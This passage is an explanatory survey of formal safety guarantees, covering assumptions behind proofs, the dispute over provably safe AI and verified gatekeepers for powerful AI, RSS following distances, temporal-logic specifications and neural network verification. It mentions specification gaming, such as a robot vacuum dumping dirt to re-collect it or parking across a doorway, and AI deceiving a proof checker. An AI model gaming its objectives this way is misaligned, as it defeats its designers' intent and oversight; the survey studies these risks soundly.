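All five comparisons lead to the same question of when a proof about a model is also true of a real machine. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, answer it with a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The model is m, and x is the material engineers used to design the machine, such as training data. The real machine is w, and e is the environment it operates in. The letter u stands for all four together. Ĝ is the guarantee that someone has proved about the model, G is the corresponding claim about the real machine, and A is the set of assumptions that connect them. In words, if the model satisfies Ĝ and the assumptions hold, the real machine satisfies G.

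In the car-following example, m is the pair of cars in the equations and w is an actual car with its tyres and sensors. Ĝ is the claim that the modelled cars never collide, and G is the same claim about the real ones. The assumptions A include the limit on the front car's braking, the accuracy of the measured gap, and the claim that real cars move as the equations predict. A proof can establish Ĝ but not A, because A concerns the real machine and its surroundings as well as the model. Li and colleagues do require every assumption to be falsifiable, so a test could at least show that it is wrong.

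Some assumptions involve all four elements. A common one is that the data a machine encounters in use follow the same statistical pattern as the data used to train and calibrate it. A version of this assumption failed for kangaroos because the data came from moose, a different population of animals.

Li and colleagues read 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published from 2014 to 2024, to find out which assumptions researchers state. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, applying 637 labels in total. About 54 percent of these labels concerned modelling, mostly how the researchers had represented the system and whether the representation was accurate. Only 8.5 percent concerned sensing or perception. Assumptions about human behaviour were rare, and so were assumptions specific to neural networks, even though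 many of the systems contained such networks.

Safety was the most common type of guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of its support than they did for performance or feasibility. A reader may see a safety theorem without learning how accurate the camera has to be. Many of the safety guarantees also held only from certain starting states, just as the car-following theorem requires the cars to start far enough apart.

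The percentages are rough. Li and colleagues assigned the labels by hand, and they acknowledge that the broad label for modelling choices may have absorbed some assumptions about sensing. Their search probably favoured theoretical work over studies of deployed machines, and some authors may have omitted assumptions for lack of space. The survey therefore describes what researchers write down, and manufacturers may know more about their sensors than these papers suggest.

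Researchers can state a sensing assumption precisely. Li and colleagues cite a paper by Yang and Ozay on controllers that sometimes lose measurements. Its guarantee holds as long as at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which an engineer could check against a log of the sensor's output. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely state such conditions and report how the guarantee changes as sensing gets worse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise lists the match between the verified model and the implemented system, along with the soundness of the proof, as measures of the quality of formal evidence.

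### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Several researchers have proposed using proof far more widely, to control even very powerful AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They propose hardware that runs a program only when given a proof that the program obeys stated rules. Drones and machines that make DNA would also need proofs of safety to operate.

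Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general scheme with three components: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof relating the two.

Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of both proposals in 2024. Dickson's first objection is that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about a physical machine is at best a proof about an approximation, valid for a short time. The other objections concern what it would take to do better:

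- **Complexity.** To predict whether a new virus is harmful, Dickson argues, one would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.
- **Data.** A simulation needs an accurate starting state. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
- **Timing.** AI may help to find proofs, but human experts have already spent millions of hours on the modelling. Dickson expects major help with that only from superintelligent AI, which would arrive too late to prevent the dangers.
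- **Identity.** Even with a valid proof, a buyer cannot easily tell that the machine on the table is the machine in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

Dickson also considers the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its software for internal faults. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 percent.

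Omohundro replied that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. The history of chips supports this. Designers of cars and robots also have some of this freedom. For example, they can give a simple controller authority over a complicated one. But they cannot redesign what the machine will encounter, such as a kangaroo.

Omohundro also pointed out that engineers build bridges successfully by following established rules, and suggested that software could prove that a design follows them. Such a proof would catch honest mistakes but offer less protection against a designer who wanted the bridge to fall, since that person could search for a weak design that obeys every rule. Training a controller is also a search, and even without any such intention, it can produce behaviour that satisfies a rule in a way nobody wanted, like the vacuum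 cleaner that dumps its own dirt.

Another reply is to ask narrower questions. Omohundro proposes a machine that makes only DNA sequences carrying a valid digital signature from an authority that has approved them. The proof would then concern signatures and the machine's controls, which are much closer to arithmetic, and nobody would have to predict the effect of every sequence on the human body. Biologists would still have to judge which sequences should be approved, but they may be able to do so case by case.

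Narrower questions also weaken Dickson's argument about complexity. To keep a robot arm from striking a person's hand, engineers can assume that the hand moves at no more than 2 metres per second instead of simulating the person's brain. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, it must begin stopping while the hand is still at least 0.6 metres away, plus the distance the arm covers in that time. The assumption might be false for someone who stumbles, but engineers can measure how fast hands move. A robot designed this way stops more often than it needs to.

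Nor does a guarantee about a physical system have to be short-lived. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring, where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring, v the speed and x the distance from the resting point. Without friction, the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k), no matter how long the weight swings. Nobody has to simulate the motion to know this. Friction only reduces the energy, so the limit survives in a more realistic model. A push from outside can add energy and break it, which makes the absence of such a push an environment assumption.

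The third reply is that the proposals do not demand certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper limit on the probability of harm, and Omohundro agrees that engineers cannot prevent all physical failures and can only make them less likely and less damaging. Dickson answers that such limits are of little use against the most serious dangers, because a DNA machine that makes a deadly virus only 1 percent of the time is not safe, especially if someone is trying to misuse it. He also suspects that a weak guarantee would need almost as detailed a model as a strong one.

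Dickson's argument is stronger for weapons and determined attackers. An attacker looks for cases in which the assumptions fail, so the frequency of those cases in ordinary use is a poor measure of the risk. In road traffic, by contrast, societies already accept some accidents, most other drivers are not trying to cause a crash, and engineers can observe how often a braking limit fails. A limit on the probability of a collision would be valuable there even if it were far from zero.

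Dickson is right that a proof alone cannot establish how a physical machine will behave, and the formula from Li and colleagues shows the same. The case against proofs about physical machines is much weaker when the claim is a limit on one measurable quantity and the assumptions behind it can also be measured. Either way, someone still has to check that the car leaving the factory has the brakes, sensors and network weights that the proof describes.

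### What AI theorem provers change

Dickson and Omohundro both expected AI to get better at finding proofs, and it has. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a specialist in formal methods describes using a team of AI agents to build and verify a complete computing system, from an application to a chip design ready for manufacture. The work took one person five weeks and needed only consumer AI subscriptions. The author does not claim other researchers would get the same result.

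Companies are moving in the same direction. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how Harmonic's AI agent Aristotle fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version gives the same results as the original.

AI suits this work because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A small, trusted program can check every step, so engineers do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. A sound checker rejects an invalid proof whether the AI made a mistake or tried to deceive them.

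No such checker exists for the assumptions in A. Someone has to observe cars to learn whether they ever brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. AI can help, for instance by analysing recorded traffic or suggesting assumptions that the engineers overlooked, but it cannot find events in the recordings that no camera has captured. If no kangaroo has crossed the test track, more proofs about the braking controller will not show how the distance estimate behaves when one does.

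Proofs that are easy to produce would still be useful to makers of cars and robots, who could verify a network again each time they retrain it. They could also repeat a proof with a front car that brakes at 9 or 10, or with a less accurate sensor, to find out which assumptions the result depends on most. They would then know where to focus their measurements. More detailed models would also become practical, although they usually need more data to justify them.

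Specifications become more important as proofs become easier to produce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on software agents, concludes that current methods for translating plain language into formal requirements usually produce well-formed statements but often get the meaning wrong. A verifier can then prove the wrong statement, giving false assurance. The same could happen with instructions to a robot. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to understand and audit them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also expects AI coding agents to make verification easier and more widely applicable, but cautions that verification cannot eliminate all risks.

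### Research programmes in 2026

Ammann's programme is the largest practical test of these ideas described so far. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has committed £59 million to it, according to its *Funded projects*. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

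Two developments changed the plan. First, AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models would probably acquire the necessary abilities, so paying a team to develop specialised AI for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA cancelled that work and moved its £18 million to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Second, according to Ammann, who now directs the programme, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

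The programme had concentrated on controlling physical systems, but it now covers software and hardware more broadly, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In an earlier American military research programme, HACMS, verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems such as a crewed helicopter.

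ARIA says it chose this area because AI-assisted cyberattacks are urgent and information technology gives faster feedback. The five conditions also come closest to holding there. As of May 2026, work on physical systems was planned for later. For that work, Ammann describes certifying a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as one unit, and lists robots in human environments among the possible applications.

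In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Casper and Mindermann write that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They still consider the research worth continuing, because a numerical limit on the probability of certain behaviours could bring AI closer to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors. The approaches they mention include turning what a network has learned into ordinary code, building verifiable models of how an AI system affects its surroundings, and assembling systems from smaller verified components. Their conclusion about current methods concerns models that can attempt almost any task, whereas a controller that only chooses a car's acceleration can fail in far fewer ways.

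## Choosing the bound and writing down its assumptions

Most bounded specifications can be written as "under assumptions A, quantity Q stays within bound B for time T, with probability at least 1 − ε, at confidence 1 − δ." For one car following another, an engineer might write, "If the road is dry and the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, the gap stays at least 2 metres for an hour of driving, with probability at least 0.999999, at 99 percent confidence."

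### Filling in the template

The quantity Q has to be something an instrument can measure, such as the distance between two bumpers, rather than "safety". Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, begin with an informal definition in which emergency braking is safe if it prevents accidents in prescribed situations, "at least up to some tolerable quantity". To fill in the template, someone has to specify the situations and the tolerable quantity.

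For two cars, the bound B is the smallest gap allowed between them. The cars touch when the gap is zero, so a bound of 2 metres leaves a margin. For a robot arm that might press against a person, B would be the largest force allowed, and choosing it requires medical evidence about how much force injures people.

The time T matters most when failures are possible, because small risks add up. At one failure per million hours, a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, would break the bound about once every ten days.

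The permitted chance of failure during T is ε. Setting it to zero gives a worst-case bound. The confidence level 1 − δ describes the evidence for ε. Engineers estimate ε from limited data, and they may have been lucky in what they observed. At 99 percent confidence, if they repeated the study many times on fresh data, their stated limit on ε would be correct at least 99 times in 100. A pure proof involves no sampling, so its δ is zero.

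The assumptions A contain everything else that has to be true, such as the accuracy of the sensors and the starting gap. If measurements give an upper limit on the probability that a condition fails, engineers can remove the condition from A and add that limit to ε, as in the earlier example of the front car's braking. A condition that nobody has measured should stay in A, where readers can see it.

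### Writing the requirement in temporal logic

Ordinary sentences are often vague about time. "The car keeps a gap of 2 metres" could mean always, usually or on average. Verification tools therefore take requirements in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment from now on". In metric temporal logic, each symbol can also carry a time limit. The formula

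□≤3600 (gap ≥ 2)

means that the gap is at least 2 metres at every moment of the next 3,600 seconds. Probabilistic versions of the logic can add the ε:

P≥0.999999 ( □≤3600 (gap ≥ 2) )

The confidence level stays outside the formula, because it concerns how well engineers know that the formula is true.

Temporal logic can also express deadlines. Suppose a car must brake at 6 metres per second squared or more within half a second of the gap becoming unsafe. With d for the safe gap and → for "implies", an engineer might write

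□ ( gap < d → ◇≤0.5 (braking ≥ 6) )

A car could satisfy this formula just by tapping its brakes hard twice a second. A better formula requires the car to be braking or stationary whenever the gap has been unsafe throughout the previous half second.

Let φ be the assumption and ψ the requirement. It is safer to specify that ψ holds at every moment up to which φ has always held than to write □φ → □ψ. The latter formula guarantees nothing if φ fails at any time, even long after ψ has been violated. A car that caused a crash at nine o'clock would still comply with it if a car in front braked too hard at ten. Inductive proofs like the one for the two cars establish the safer version, because they work forwards through time and never depend on what happens later.

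Engineers can write requirements in a restricted form of English instead of symbols, using a tool called FRET that gives each sentence a fixed meaning in time. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a project in which researchers used FRET to write 20 requirements for a robot arm designed to capture space debris, on matters such as contact location and force. Some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

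A formula containing numbers can yield a margin as well as a yes or no. For □ (gap ≥ 2), the margin of a run is its smallest gap minus 2 metres. A search program can look for runs with smaller and smaller margins. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe a search of this general kind on real driving software, with a simulated pedestrian who hesitates while crossing the road. More than 1,000 simulated tests produced several dozen violations of requirements written in metric temporal logic. The researchers repeated selected cases on a test track with a robotic dummy and saw several unsafe runs and one collision.

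### Why a bound is easier to prove than correctness

A multiplier must return one exact answer, so an analysis that might be off by one in the last digit cannot prove it correct. A bound can be proved with a less precise analysis. If the smallest possible gap is 3.4 metres and the required gap is 2 metres, an analysis that underestimates the gap by as much as a metre still proves that the requirement is met. Engineers can therefore use over-approximations, as Intel's engineers did with their X's. Most methods for computing the reachable set of a car with a neural network controller depend on over-approximation.

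The errors have to be in the safe direction. Air resistance helps a car to stop, so leaving it out of the rear car's model is safe because it overestimates the stopping distance. Leaving it out for the front car is unsafe, because that car will stop sooner than modelled. At 30 metres per second, air resistance decelerates a typical car at roughly 0.25 metres per second squared, and the assumed limit on the front car's deceleration has to include this.

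A bound also lets engineers prove something about a simple controller instead of a complicated one. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes safety rules that pair a condition the car can check now with a response that avoids a collision whenever the car begins it while the condition holds. The theorem does not depend on the software that normally drives, which could be a neural network with billions of weights, as long as the car switches to the simple response in time. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes this as treating the vehicle as a black box and imposing a contract on it. This approach would not help verify a multiplier, because any fallback circuit would also have to multiply correctly.

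When engineers cannot prove a bound, they can often base one on measurements, as with pedestrian speed. A review by the engineering body IEEE, summarised in a presentation (IEEE, 2022), found a maximum walking speed of 1.8 metres per second in one laboratory study and 4 for jogging. It also included a running speed of 12.4 metres per second, about the pace of the fastest sprinters in history. At that speed, a person would cross a lane 3.5 metres wide in 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds at the walking speed. A car that assumed any pedestrian might run that fast would have to drive very slowly through towns.

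### What a bound costs

One drawback of over-approximation is excessive caution. Every over-approximation includes events that cannot happen, and the machine has to stop or slow down for them too. A loose analysis therefore reduces permissiveness, which is how freely a system can operate within its safety limits.

A guarantee can also hold without being useful, as when a car meets a distance bound by staying parked. Contradictory assumptions cause the same problem and are harder to notice. If A requires the front car both to stop and to stay above 20 metres per second, no run satisfies A, and every claim of the form "if A, then ψ" is true. Engineers can guard against this by producing at least one run in which all the assumptions hold and the machine does something useful. They can also require progress, such as reaching the next junction within two minutes if the lane is clear. Each such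 requirement rules out some useless solutions but makes the proof harder.

The largest drawback is the dependence on the assumptions A, which for a car cover tyres, weather and other road users. The safe following distance, for example, can depend strongly on them.

### The safe following distance

The earlier formula for the two cars is the simplest rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a scheme that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye. They based it on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

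In the version below, the subscript 1 refers to the rear car and 2 to the front car:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| d | smallest safe gap, taken as zero if the formula gives a negative number | 39 m |
| v₁ | present speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| v₂ | present speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | longest time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s |
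| a | greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b₁ | least braking that the rear car then applies | 6 m/s² |
| b₂ | hardest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the half second before it brakes, the rear car covers 15.25 metres and speeds up to 31 metres per second. It needs another 80.1 metres to stop. The front car covers 56.25 metres while stopping, so the safe gap is 15.25 + 80.1 − 56.25, or about 39 metres.

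If the front car can brake at 9 metres per second squared, it stops in 50 metres and the safe gap grows to about 45 metres. The rear car's brakes matter more. If it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 120 metres to stop after the response time, and the safe gap is about 79 metres. A response time of one second instead of half a second would increase the original safe gap from 39 metres to 60. Hasuo quotes example values from the literature of 0.3 seconds for the response time and, in metres per second squared, 2 for the rear car's acceleration, 4 for its braking and 8 for the front car's braking. These give a safe gap of 70 metres at this speed.

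In the template, Q is the gap, B requires it to stay above zero, T is unlimited, and ε and δ are both zero. All the uncertainty is in A, which includes the limits in the table and the accuracy of the measured gap and speeds.

The proof has to show that the cars never touch, but the formula only compares where they stop. That comparison is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear car (b₂ > b₁). Once the front car is slower, it stays slower until it stops, and the gap keeps shrinking. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula covers both cases.

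The formula can fail if the rear car has the better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, noticed that the cars can collide while braking even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 6 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula gives a safe gap of only 0.3 metres. But the rear car gains 1 metre on the front car during the response time and another 4 metres before their speeds are equal, so the gap needs to be 5 metres. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases.

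The proof of the original theorem assumes that b₁ is less than b₂, so the theorem was not false. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention this assumption in the middle of the proof but not in the theorem statement, where a user of the formula would look. Hasuo lists it with the parameters and calls it crucial. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, include it among the explicit preconditions of their proof, which they checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Their invariant is that the rear car is behind the front car and would stop behind it if both braked from their current speeds.

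RSS also covers cars that meet head-on in a single lane. Both must then brake, and with the example values for each car, the safe gap is about 191 metres. RSS has a separate formula for sideways distances. As *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains, two vehicles are in a dangerous situation only if the gap is too short both lengthwise and sideways, so cars may drive alongside each other in neighbouring lanes.

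In heavier traffic, the car works out a limit on its acceleration for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules to make this possible. If they had also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached quickly from behind, it might have had to accelerate for one vehicle and brake for another. They would then have had to analyse all the vehicles together, with a different kind of proof.

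### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. The main response so far is IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in April 2022. It lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider in common situations, such as following another vehicle, passing a cyclist or approaching a junction with a blocked view. The assumptions concern "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate.

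When a car follows another road user, the standard requires developers to assume a maximum for how hard that road user will brake, but lets them choose the number. With the example values, assuming 7 metres per second squared gives a gap of 31 metres, and assuming 10 gives 50. Germany has allowed automated vehicles to assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 10. In early 2022, the IEEE working group knew of only one other such figure in regulation, the 5 metres per second squared above which a United Nations rule treats braking by an automated lane-keeping system as an emergency manoeuvre.

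A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing and validating the values, and an amendment in May 2026 added more situations and types of road user. According to IEEE (2026), all eight voting members of the working group were companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators occasionally attended as observers. IEEE excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard and does not claim that compliance makes the whole system safe. The standard makes assumptions easier to compare, but it largely lets manufacturers decide between a shorter gap and a safer one.

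### Criticisms of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some critics find RSS too cautious. *ScenePilot* (2026), which uses the scheme to generate difficult test situations, describes RSS distances as intentionally conservative. Conservative distances suit a guarantee but hide situations that are dangerous yet still escapable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the parameters control how cautious the scheme is. An automated car usually responds faster than a person and can brake more effectively, so it can use a smaller ρ and a larger b₁. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), a follow-up proposal, also aimed to keep cars out of dangerous situations without disturbing the flow of traffic.

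The example numbers give some support to both sides. At 30 metres per second, a 39-metre gap is 1.3 seconds, shorter than the two seconds drivers commonly learn to leave. A 79-metre gap is 2.6 seconds, and on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into it, forcing the automated car to brake each time to restore its distance. How cautious RSS looks in practice depends mainly on how much braking the manufacturer can rely on.

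Koopman and colleagues doubt that a manufacturer can rely on any single figure for braking ability. Brakes overheat and wear out, hills reduce their effect, and a tight bend uses up grip that the car needs for stopping. In snow, the front car's tyres may be on cleared road while the rear car's are on ice. They calculated safe gaps for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second with many combinations of braking ability. The gaps ranged from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, the largest being for a rear car on ice behind a front car with excellent grip. Using the worst case everywhere would make the car useless on a dry summer day.

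They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as flat dry motorway or steep icy hill, and proving a separate bound for each. The car could still misjudge which domain it is in, and they treat that risk as a probability, informed by the temperature, maps and other evidence. The approach fits the template well because each small domain has its own A and B, and a wrong choice of domain counts towards ε. But the car must recognise a change of domain before it matters, and a patch of ice may become apparent only when the tyres reach it. The criticism came partly from Mobileye's then owner, Intel, which funded the research and employed one of the researchers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had also accepted that wet, icy and snowy roads might need different values.

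Another objection is that a car can obey RSS and still crash. A car boxed in on a motorway may have no escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree, and reply that a car can avoid every such situation only by never leaving the car park. They promise instead that the automated car will not cause an accident, and that there would be no accidents if everyone followed the rules. This promise is weaker than passengers might expect, because it limits the car's share of the blame and not the number of collisions.

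RSS may even assign blame wrongly. Under RSS, a vehicle that departs from its proper response is responsible if a collision follows. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that the departure may have helped other road users. For example, a car might brake less than the rule requires to avoid being hit by a lorry behind it. The fifth common-sense rule partly answers this objection by requiring a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

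That rule is harder to prove anything about than the following distance, which can be measured. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS gives equations of motion but does not state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences mechanically. The study formalizes them in a logic of obligation and permission. Hasuo offers only an informal argument that the following-distance rule respects all five principles, because words such as "recklessly" have no exact definition.

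### How a requirement goes wrong

Even a measurable quantity can be the wrong one. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that, when asked to collect as much dirt as possible, dumps its dirt in order to clean it up again. Replacing that objective with a bound does not help. If the floor has 50 grams of dirt on it, a robot can meet a requirement to collect at least 100 grams an hour only by dumping dirt and collecting it again.

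A requirement about the floor itself is better, but it still needs care. An engineer might ask for no more than 5 grams of dirt on the floor at all times, but the robot would fail as soon as someone came in with muddy shoes. A more realistic version allows an hour to clean up:

□ ( dirt > 5 → ◇≤1 hour (dirt ≤ 5) )

The robot that dumps its dirt can satisfy this requirement too, if it cleans up again within the hour. The engineer therefore has to add that the robot never puts dirt on the floor. The robot could still meet both requirements by parking across the doorway so that nobody can bring dirt in.

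Russell and colleagues note that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. Verification tools can help a little, because they can search for runs that satisfy a formula as well as runs that violate it. People can then check whether they would want a robot to behave as it does in the satisfying runs.

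## Proving the bound for a neural network controller

The following-distance formula is short enough for a person to reason about, but a neural network that does the same job may contain thousands of weights. To prove that a car driven by such a network keeps its distance, engineers need to know which accelerations the network can command and how the gap changes as the network issues a new command ten times a second. Tools for analysing the network alone are more mature than tools for analysing the whole loop of network and car, and the loop analysis builds on them.

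### Bounding the output of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with two such neurons is small enough to check by hand:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

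Suppose the specification is y ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic keeps only the lowest and highest values that each number can take. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so y is at most 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the specification, because it includes the case where both neurons output 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 removes the impossible case. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

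A tool can also avoid the split by tracking how each neuron depends on x. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line joining its endpoints, (z + 1)/2. So ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1.

Linear bound propagation applies this idea to a whole network, layer by layer. If the sum z inside a neuron can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

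αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. If z cannot be negative, ReLU(z) is exactly z, and if z cannot be positive, it is exactly 0. The looseness therefore comes only from undecided neurons, whose sums could have either sign.

Straight lines are not always enough. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1

The true value of y is 0 until x reaches 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0. If the tool uses α = 0 for the subtracted neuron, it can prove only that y ≤ 1. The best slope, α = 1/4, improves the bound to 0.75. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 leaves the subtracted neuron always off in one part and always on in the other, and the linear bounds then give the exact maximum of 0.5 in both.

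Branch and bound automates this procedure. The tool computes a bound and stops if the bound proves the specification. Otherwise it splits the problem, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating an undecided neuron as on in one branch and off in the other, and computes a new bound for each part. Most tools also search for an input that breaks the specification. The tool stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

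### Why the number of cases can explode

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so N of them can produce up to 2ᴺ cases. A small network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ combinations of on and off. Good bounds eliminate most of these. If they determine whether 90 of the neurons are on or off, at most 1,024 combinations remain, and many of those may be impossible, just as the two neurons in the first example can never both be on.

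No known method avoids the explosion for every network. Deciding whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems that no known method always solves quickly. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof of this result and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result to bounded specifications, which require that the single output not exceed a limit t. The problem is hard for any t and any range of inputs with nonzero volume.

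The reason is that a small network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in every other. More neurons can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at both values and positive between them. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

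These are worst-case results, so they do not predict how long a tool will take to verify a particular cruise controller, whose designers were not trying to make verification hard.

### The 2026 competition

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures how the tools perform in practice. The organisers give each tool a network, a property and a time limit, and ask for a proof or a counterexample. Thirteen tools took part in the latest round, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track had 3,373 problems, and the networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools a year earlier.

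α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of how much branching matters. It searches for counterexamples and propagates linear bounds, but never splits a problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Branching does not account for the whole difference between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, because SuperSimple attempted 17 sets of problems and α,β-CROWN attempted 24.

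The 94 percent figure depends on which problems the organisers included. A set entered the main track if at least half the participants voted for it, and some contributors had already removed problems that were too easy. The largest networks classify images, and the properties usually concern small changes to one picture, whereas a controller must behave safely over its whole range of speeds and distances. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that tools which check small neighbourhoods of inputs can sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLU neurons, but the largest network they themselves verified over its full range of inputs had 270.

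The verifiers are complicated programs and may contain bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. To catch such errors, the competition includes problems with known answers, among them 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks. A counterexample is easy to check, but the tools do not yet have to supply a checkable proof when they report that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal.

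### Trouble with rounding

Most verification methods treat weights and inputs as real numbers, but computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 1. Two programs that run the same network but add the numbers in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs.

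Rounding errors caused disputes over counterexamples very close to a limit. Suppose a network must never output more than 5, and its true maximum is 4.99999. One tool correctly proves the property. Another reports a counterexample because its rounded arithmetic gives 5.00001 for some input. Earlier competitions accepted violations within a small tolerance, which in effect changed the property being checked, so both answers could count as correct.

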